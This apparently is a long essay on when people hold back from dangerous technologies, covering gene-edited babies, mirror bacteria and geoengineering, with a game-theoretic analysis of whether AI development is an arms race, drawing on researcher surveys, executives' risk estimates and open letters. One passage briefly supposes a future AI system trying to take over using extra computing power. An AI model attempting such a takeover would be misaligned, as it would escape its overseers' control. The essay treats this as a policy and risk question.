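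The restraint now looks less secure. In 2025, at least three American companies were working towards gene-edited babies: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It said it would go beyond research only if the method proved safe. The same year, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. None of the companies had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

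The objection about laws shows that edited babies are not an example of norms working alone. Grace's claim holds up better, because she predicted similar local rules and most of these countries wrote their laws separately. But hardly anyone has yet had to turn down a safe and useful version of the technology.

### The scientists who changed their minds about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. None exists, but two scientists who have warned against making one wrote in Think Global Health that doing so could be possible in 10 to 30 years.

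In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Such bacteria might have produced drugs that the body breaks down slowly. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes. That year the foundation awarded three million dollars for a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German agencies also funded work on mirror biology.

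A 1992 letter in *Science* had already pointed out the danger, saying that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies). Few researchers took this seriously while the technology seemed remote. By 2019 the relevant knowledge was scattered among people who rarely talked to each other. Chemists didn't know how close biologists had come to building cells from scratch, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Glass recalls that the Virginia meeting included no immunologist.

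That year, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks. In 2022 he described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, and neither could the specialists Relman consulted. In late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought that the body could make antibodies against a molecule of any shape. Then he realised that the immune system has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, and that the receptors it uses for this are themselves left- or right-handed.

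The scientists shared their reasons, whereas people in the queue for the tonic saw one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. The scientists' agreement should therefore carry more weight than a cascade would, though they could still all be wrong about something that nobody can yet test.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, say that most of them had been sceptical at first, and that some had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

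- Immune systems might not detect a mirror bacterium, so it could multiply inside people, animals and plants.
- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.
- It could still find food, because *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and a mirror version could do the same.
- Biologists could make it depend on a chemical not found in nature, but it might evolve to do without the chemical, or somebody could easily remove the safeguard.

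They add that the benefits would be small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

The warning seems to have had an effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the co-authors don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out supporting it. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* describes a joint statement by the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association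 that such organisms should never be created. Most of these are non-binding recommendations. The funders' decisions probably matter more, because building a mirror bacterium would be very expensive.

Critics doubt both the danger and the urgency. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist Andrew Ellington argues that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and wouldn't survive well. Other scientists note that certain sugar molecules already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried to refute the central argument.

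Of the three cases, mirror life comes closest to people leaving sand alone. Apparently no specific law prohibited it, and the researchers' grants and ambitions gave them reasons to continue. They changed course after hearing an argument that a mirror bacterium could kill the person who made it, which gives anyone who believes it a selfish reason to stop. Stigma may now help to keep others away, but it can't explain why the first few researchers changed their minds. Organised effort also helped. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose funders include Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation, has spread the warning since.

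The case is weak because the scientists gave up little. They abandoned an organism that nobody could make for at least a decade, and whose main uses had substitutes. The objection about weak demand is therefore stronger here than the one about laws. It is also far too early to know whether the restraint will last.

A better test may come with mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, would stop before making them because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly easy after that. Zhu thinks they are worth developing because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, former members of a US advisory board on biosecurity recall that well-informed people often disagreed about dangerous experiments because the disputes were partly about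 values. More information might therefore not settle the disagreement over mirror ribosomes.

Adamala and colleagues evidently don't expect information alone to be enough. They also recommend introducing laws, restricting the making of a complete mirror genome, and considering whether to monitor purchases of certain mirror molecules. This seems wise, because the unilateralist's curse applies to mirror life as much as to sulphate particles, and a single laboratory that disagreed could go ahead and make it.

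### Other temptations, and who was tempted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects similar cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. Mirror life would fit this definition poorly because its makers would share the danger. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

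| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after local opposition grew into national movements |
| Covid vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

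Worldwide figures like these overstate the temptation, because nobody could have collected most of the money. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little more by selling them a month or two sooner. This objection largely rules out the vaccines as an example of a company resisting profit.

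Korzekwa thinks that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, so somebody would have gained, but much of the restraint came from laws and regulations. Public opposition shaped those rules, which differ greatly between countries. France built many reactors, while Italy banned them. This would have been a failure of coordination if countries had needed to act alike.

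Geoengineering is the best of the three for Grace's purposes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year, and that a large country might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year. That is a real gain, though far smaller than the trillions in the table. No treaty clearly forbids it. Scientists avoided publishing on the subject until Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo in 2006. Only one or two papers had appeared each year before then, but by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed them and campaigners fought particular proposals.

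Restraint on geoengineering is partly prudence, since a government has good reason not to alter the climate with an untested method. But the lack of tests is a result of opposition from scientists and small campaign groups, who may therefore have held back governments that never shared their objections.

Delay can also lead to more delay. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number built. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which left nuclear power less competitive and gave people another reason not to build it. Still, restraint is not guaranteed to last. An American company, Make Sunsets, began releasing small balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022, and in 2025 another geoengineering company, Stardust, raised $60 million from investors.

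### The cases that didn't make the list

Grace and AI Impacts both looked for technologies that people seemed to have resisted. AI Impacts says it searched for possible cases, partly by brainstorming, and then chose a promising one. This is a sensible way to study how restraint works, but it can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. So even if every case on Grace's list is sound, the list does not show that slowing technologies for caution is "commonplace", as she states.

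For a fairer count, researchers could list every technology that prominent scientists had publicly asked their colleagues to leave alone, and then check what happened to each. The list would include recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies, mirror life, and experiments to make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to pause the bird flu experiments for sixty days. The pause lasted about a year, and then the work resumed.

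In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to help infertile women have children. The biologist James Watson was among those who warned that the method might produce damaged babies. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. More than ten million have been born since, and the worst fears about their health proved mistaken.

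Someone compiling a list like Grace's in 1975 might well have included IVF as a valuable technology that ethical concern had kept out of use. But infertile couples wanted children very much, and two determined men were enough to show it could be done. Once healthy babies were born, the disapproval lost much of its force. Companies working on embryo editing presumably hope that disapproval of their work will weaken in the same way.

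## Whether AI development is a prisoners' dilemma

A government that bans gene-edited babies doesn't expect to be conquered by a rival that allows them. Many people think advanced AI is different, because whoever builds it first might gain power over everyone else. If so, a cautious developer who held back would just let a reckless one win. Grace accepts that an arms race is a prisoners' dilemma, but doubts that AI development is an arms race, because the winner might die along with everybody else.

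### From an arms race to a suicide race

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a company or a country. In Grace's version of an arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. If both build, nothing changes hands and each is 1 unit poorer. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

She then replaces the weapons with AI that might destroy the world. If anyone builds it, everyone loses 10 units with probability *p*. If the world survives, the arms race has its usual result. If Alice builds alone, she uses 1 unit to build, then loses 10 with probability *p* or gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 9 − 20*p*. Bob loses 10 whether the AI destroys the world or Alice uses it to take what he has. If both build, each uses 1 unit and loses 10 with probability *p*, an average of −1 − 10*p*.

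| Race to build AI | Bob builds | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice builds | −1 − 10*p*, −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p*, −10 |
| Alice holds back | −10, 9 − 20*p* | 0, 0 |

If Bob holds back, Alice gains by building only when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If Bob builds, she gains by building too when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

| Chance of destruction | Alice's best choice if Bob builds | Alice's best choice if Bob holds back | Kind of game |
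|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build | Build | Prisoners' dilemma |
| From 0.45 to 0.9 | Build | Hold back | Assurance game |
| Above 0.9 | Hold back | Hold back | Like eating sand |

Grace worked out the payoffs when *p* is 0, one half and 1. When *p* is one half, a lone builder gets −1, so each player wants to do whatever the other does. When *p* is 1, which she calls the suicide race, a player has no reason to build just because others are building.

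The assurance game still requires a lot of trust. When *p* is one half, Alice should hold back only if she thinks Bob is less than 20 percent likely to build. When *p* is 0.7, she can hold back even if she thinks he is up to about 71 percent likely to build.

### Different payoffs, different games

Grace acknowledges that she made up these payoffs, so the thresholds are not evidence of where the real ones lie. Each row below changes only one feature of her game.

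| Change to the game | Always build if *p* is below | Never build if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Destruction costs everyone 100 instead of 10 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Being overtaken costs 2 instead of 10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Each builder adds a separate risk of *p* | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Each builder also gains 10 if the world survives | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If extinction costs 100 units, the prisoners' dilemma disappears once the risk is above about 8 percent. But the upper threshold doesn't move. If Bob is certain to build, Alice faces the same risk of extinction whatever she does, so how bad extinction would be doesn't affect her choice. A greater fear of extinction gives her more reason to hold back only if she thinks Bob might hold back too, though a small chance may be enough. When *p* is one half,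 she now needs to put that chance at only 8 percent, down from 80 percent.

A loss of 10 for being overtaken fits two hostile countries better than two companies. A company that falls behind may lose customers and prestige, but its staff will probably keep their homes and their government. If the loss is only 2, Alice should stay out of the race once *p* is above one half, even if Bob is certain to build.

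Grace's game also leaves out the benefits of AI, apart from what one player takes from the other. Suppose each builder gains an extra 10 from things like new medicines if the world survives. Both players are then better off if both build than if neither does, as long as *p* is below 0.45, so they have no dilemma and would see little point in an agreement to stop. The game is a prisoners' dilemma only when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.63.

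### One optimist is enough

In these games Alice and Bob agree about the risk. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones but Bob thinks *p* is 0.2. If Alice holds back, he expects 5 from building and 0 from holding back. If she builds, he expects −3 from building and −10 from holding back. He therefore builds whatever she does.

Alice thinks *p* is 0.7. If Bob agreed with her and she trusted him, both could hold back and get 0. But she expects him to build, so she compares −8 for building with −10 for holding back, and builds too. If she thought *p* was 0.95, she would hold back, because building would give her −10.5. Bob would still build, so that wouldn't save anyone.

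One optimist can therefore undo restraint that rests on shared information. Under the unilateralist's curse, the optimist does the harm alone, but here he also gives people who are more worried than he is a reason to join in. If each builder adds a separate risk, as in the fourth row of the table, Alice would just barely stay out when she thinks *p* is 0.7. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether another competitor makes the race more dangerous.

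Better information would help if it convinced Bob that *p* was above 0.45. But Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that people may not settle the basic disagreements about AI until it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and wants a pause now because he doesn't expect the evidence to produce agreement in time. If he is right, AI differs importantly from sand, because people can learn what eating sand does without everyone eating it.

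People may also disagree about who can build AI safely, and overconfidence in their own care can turn an assurance game into a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe their own AI has a 30 percent chance of destroying the world and the other's has a 70 percent chance. Each expects to gain 3 by building alone, so each builds. If both accepted that they were probably no more careful than the other, they would put the risk at 50 percent and could both hold back.

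### What AI researchers say about the risk

Grace has led all four of AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading venues in 2023. Respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 people (about 10 percent) replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

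Respondents to one question estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Their median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered the same question in the 2023 survey, and their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

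The spread of the estimates matters more here than the average. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. With Grace's original payoffs, researchers at 1, 10 and 25 percent would all face a prisoners' dilemma. If extinction means losing 100 units, those at 10 and 25 percent would face an assurance game, while those at 1 percent would still want to build regardless of what others did.

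Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents, across three versions of the question, put the risk at 10 percent or more. If the heads of four companies held views as varied as these, the chance that all four would put the risk that high is about 7 percent.

The survey's figures aren't estimates of *p*, however. The question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, and sets no date. It is also about what will happen, whereas *p* is the risk if somebody builds the dangerous system. A researcher who expects governments to ban such systems could give a low answer while thinking that building one would very likely kill everyone. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which is closer to an estimate of *p*.

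Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply, and we can't tell whether they were more or less worried than those who did. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. Self-selection can make a large difference. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly reworded version of the question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

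Critics also object to the question itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complains that the question invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replies that at least one survey should cover whether researchers think the risk is real. In another survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can think extinction is 10 percent likely and still worry more about misinformation this year.

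Researchers who take the risk seriously don't necessarily want to slow down. In a survey now nearly two years old, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34 percent, a slower one by 34 percent, and the current one by 29 percent. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions differed and the newer sample is small.

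### What the heads of companies say

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Hassabis has said the risk is above zero but declines to give a number.

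All the numbers Amodei and Musk have given are below 0.45. If those numbers are sincere and Grace's payoffs are right, they are in a prisoners' dilemma and would build AI whether or not their rivals did. If they think extinction is far worse than her payoffs imply, they could be in an assurance game and would stop if they trusted the others to stop. They may also have given these numbers for other reasons, such as to impress investors or to encourage regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

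Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Their position is roughly Alice's when she thinks *p* is 0.7 and expects Bob to build.

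### Whether the careful would lose to the reckless

In her 2022 essay, Grace answers several objections from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that campaigns to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and would discourage the most careful companies while reckless ones developed the technology first. He also thought global coordination would be extremely hard, partly because some countries are large, frightening and difficult to talk to. Donald Trump makes a similar argument. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing down because he worries China would gain an advantage.

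This objection assumes that others would carry on developing AI, and that it would be much worse if they won than if careful developers did. Grace questions both assumptions. If only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree. She also suspects that almost anyone with a safe and vastly intelligent AI could create a good future with it. Friends she has argued with reply that a foolish winner might use AI to lock in mistaken values permanently.

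In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model that shows why the second premise matters. Several teams race to build AI, and each chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

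Suppose two teams both know that one of them is ahead in skill by *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the other team gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average by letting it win. To overtake, that team would have to cut its own care to just below *s* − *d*, which would get it about *s* − *d*. It will accept losing only if *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can choose a care level of at most *d*/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity *e* at its maximum of 1, the winner's AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. If *e* is 0.4, the chance rises to 50 percent, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be as careful as it likes.

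Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams generally take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. Information about the dangers of AI might slow a race, but news that a rival is catching up could make teams more reckless. The model assumes that somebody will build AI and that teams choose only how carefully to do it, so it can't be used to predict whether they would all agree to stop.

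### When helping a rival pays

Grace built a spreadsheet model in which Alice and Bob each divide their effort between safety and speed. The faster player is more likely to win, but each player's safety work also makes the other's AI somewhat safer. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of killing everyone and another 7 percent chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. Bob puts all his effort into speed, and even with safe AI he has a 5 percent chance of squandering it. Alice wins half the time if she races and never if she works only on safety, but Bob's AI gets half the benefit of her safety work.

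In the model, Alice does best by working only on safety, even though the small danger and Bob's slight foolishness seem to favour racing. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and half of the full safety effort halves both dangers. If Alice races, the result is worth about 0.84 to her on average. If she works only on safety, it is worth about 0.88, although Bob always wins. Even a certain victory with no safety work would be worth only 0.86 to her.

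The result depends on Bob using Alice's safety work. If he got less than about 18 percent of its benefit, racing would be better for Alice than working only on safety. A company that publishes its safety research might reasonably expect rivals to adopt some of it, particularly if it is cheap to use, but a government working in secret probably couldn't. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and concludes only that it's hard to know whether a player in a race should speed up or slow down.

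### States that don't trust promises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that voluntary restraint by companies would achieve much. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that governments see AI as a way to gain military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality".

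They expect threats to hold states back instead. A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

Such a threat could deter an optimist without changing his mind about *p*. Suppose Bob still thinks *p* is 0.2 and plans to build alone, and that sabotage would stop the project and lose him only the 1 unit he spent. Without sabotage he expects to gain 5. If the chance of successful sabotage is above five in six, he expects to lose by building and should hold back. Unlike the people who left somebody else to confront the queue-jumper, the threatening state also has a selfish reason to act. But if several states feel threatened, each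 may still prefer that another take the risk.

The proposal depends on states being able to detect a dangerous project and stop it without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy, and recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a state would respond. These precautions would help, but a government could still make a terrible mistake by bombing a harmless project or failing to notice a dangerous one.

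Hendrycks and colleagues' dismissal of voluntary pauses seems too strong. A pause by companies wouldn't change what a government could gain by dominating others, but it might change what that government expects its rivals to do. In an assurance game, that can be enough to make restraint its best choice. They themselves write that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every state. Grace's hope that countries will adopt similar laws rests partly on this shared danger.

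### Whether delay makes AI safer

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that a slowdown could increase the risk. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving while developers held back. When development resumed, AI could advance suddenly, and a system that tried to take over would have more computing power available. Shah also fears that public pressure would produce rules that bind companies with safety teams but miss those that claim to be making ordinary tools.

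In terms of the game, Shah thinks delay could make *p* larger. His concern about computing power applies mainly to a slowdown that doesn't limit chip production. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes such limits, which would reduce this concern but wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms. Shah's concern about which companies the rules would bind is harder to answer, because a rule has to define the dangerous systems before anybody knows exactly which ones they are.

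Grace grants that faster progress now might be safer, because it could be smoother and because safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than primitive ones. She thinks these arguments could go either way. In favour of delay, she points out that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years to do something useful. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind. This argument depends on people using the extra time well.

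### Four people who could call one another

In 2022, Grace guessed that convincing about ten leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a substantial slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. In an April 2026 post about Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, she asks whether people so powerful and clever really couldn't get others to cooperate, work out how to check compliance, or get through to the leader of China.

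She is right that these problems look less hopeless for four famous billionaires and executives than for the rest of us. But she assumes that all four would prefer a joint pause to a good chance of winning. A company head who thinks the risk is 20 percent and expects enormous benefits may not. The four would also have to worry about a fifth company, whose head might act like Bob.

Irving goes further. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and could stop on their own. With Grace's original payoffs, a risk of 50 percent wouldn't justify stopping while a rival carried on. That risk would be roughly enough if a company lost 2 units instead of 10 by being overtaken, and more than enough if every extra competitor added to the danger. Irving's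 position therefore seems more plausible for companies in the same country than for hostile states.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that such coordination might be necessary.

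His reason makes most sense if the companies are in an assurance game rather than a prisoners' dilemma. One could find out by asking each of the four heads whether they would stop tomorrow if they were certain that the other three would.

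## Norms of caution among AI developers

In September 2026, the heads of four AI companies publicly supported slower development. Amodei called for it, Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk also backed the idea. But these statements committed them to very little, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would want to know what they would actually do.

In her 2022 essay, Grace mentions a way to slow AI without relying on a law. Researchers could agree that certain systems pose catastrophic risks and that nobody should develop them while those risks remain. For that to become a norm, researchers would need to know that others share their worries, and anyone who ignored the agreement would have to lose something, or at least feel out of step.

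### What a list of names adds

In 2023, the German writer Karl von Wendt proposed that common knowledge could keep people from building uncontrollable AI, much as it keeps drivers from running red lights. He wanted everyone able to build advanced AI to understand that continuing the race would probably end in disaster, and to know that the others understood it too. They would first have to believe that disaster was avoidable. The belief that dangerous AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, because someone who holds it may decide to build such AI before anyone else does.

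Von Wendt admits that knowledge often fails to change behaviour. Most people know about climate change, and many carry on as before. He also thinks the number of people both willing and able to build uncontrollable AI has to be zero, so he would add regulation, such as tracking the chips that developers need.

A red light works because all the drivers agree that it is red. AI researchers disagree too much about the danger of AI for it to be common knowledge yet, but it can be common knowledge how many people are worried and who they are.

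The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023, was partly meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, according to its preamble. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The preamble, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses the same phrase about common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety later reported that the superintelligence statement had over 50,000 signatories.

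Suppose ten of a company's fifty engineers privately think that a project should wait, and each would say so at a meeting if she were sure that three others would back her up. She might learn from an anonymous survey that nine colleagues agree with her, but not whether they would speak up or whether they expected her to. If all ten sign a public list, each knows that the others have already spoken and that they know she has, so they will probably speak up at the next meeting.

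A list of signatories shows only the minimum number of people who agree. People who don't sign may disagree, or they may be busy or afraid of their employer. It also matters who signs. The signatories of the 2025 statement include Prince Harry and the broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Neither could build superintelligence, so a developer learns nothing about her rivals from their signatures.

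### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, was more useful in this respect. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures a day after its publication. They included Amodei's and those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Musk's company was absent. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages use LinkedIn employee counts, which include many people who don't build models. Support among senior researchers was evidently much higher.

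Signing the letter didn't always take courage. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with her boss, so a colleague learns less from her signature than if the company had opposed the letter.

The signatories also asked only for ways to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In the assurance game, Ana needs to know that Ben will pitch in, but she can learn from the letter only that he would like to have the option.

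Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers were debating whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately. He would have preferred the letter to mention an option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. In reply, thezvi agreed with the substance but argued that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Both seem right. A vague letter can attract more signatures, but readers then learn less from each one about what the signer would do.

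Employees at Google and OpenAI signed another open letter in 2026 to try to keep their companies from giving way to the US military. They claimed that officials were pressing each company to abandon ethical limits by making it fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This describes an assurance game, provided that each company would prefer to refuse if the other did.

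### Promising to stop if others do

A proposal posted online in May 2026 suggested first surveying researchers at leading AI companies in the United States and China to learn what might persuade them to stop work. Researchers could then pledge to stop working on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers made the same pledge. They could fulfil it by taking a holiday or by working only on safety. The proposal was partly inspired by the scientists who stopped pursuing mirror life.

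A pledge that takes effect only when enough people sign can work where an ordinary appeal fails. Suppose 600 of 1,000 researchers would stop work for three months if at least 500 people did, but not otherwise. If someone simply asks them to stop, nobody wants to go first. With a pledge that takes effect at 500 signatures, all 600 can sign safely, because they don't have to stop unless at least 500 people sign. The Chinese families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet needed a similar assurance that enough others would join them.

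Unlike those families, a researcher might have a reason to break her pledge once enough others had joined. If stopping means losing her job, she would rather that the other 599 stopped while she kept working. Many foreign researchers in the United States would also have only 60 days to find a new employer willing to sponsor their visas. The proposal would protect signatories from their managers by publishing only the number of pledges at each company and disguising which company was which. But then nobody could shame a researcher who quietly broke her pledge.

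The author could not lead the project, and nobody seems to have started it. A walkout may also slow companies down less as AI does more of their work, though they still need their researchers. By June 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

### Making AI work shameful

The American psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that public outrage could slow AI more than regulation would. He meant a peaceful movement that made working on AI disgraceful. His argument has four steps:

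1. AI will do things that outrage people. It will take jobs, produce disturbing sexual material, and help people commit violence. Decades of films about dangerous machines have prepared the public to react strongly.
2. The outrage will turn into stigma against everyone involved, including researchers, companies and investors.
3. AI development depends on talent, money and suppliers, and stigma can cut these off. It also makes strict laws easier to pass.
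4. The stigma will spread worldwide, so developers can't escape it by moving.

The first step looks fairly sound. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, only 5 percent of Americans supported unregulated development of AI, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want AI development to be regulated without wanting the race to stop. The institute also campaigns on the subject, so an independent poll would be more convincing.

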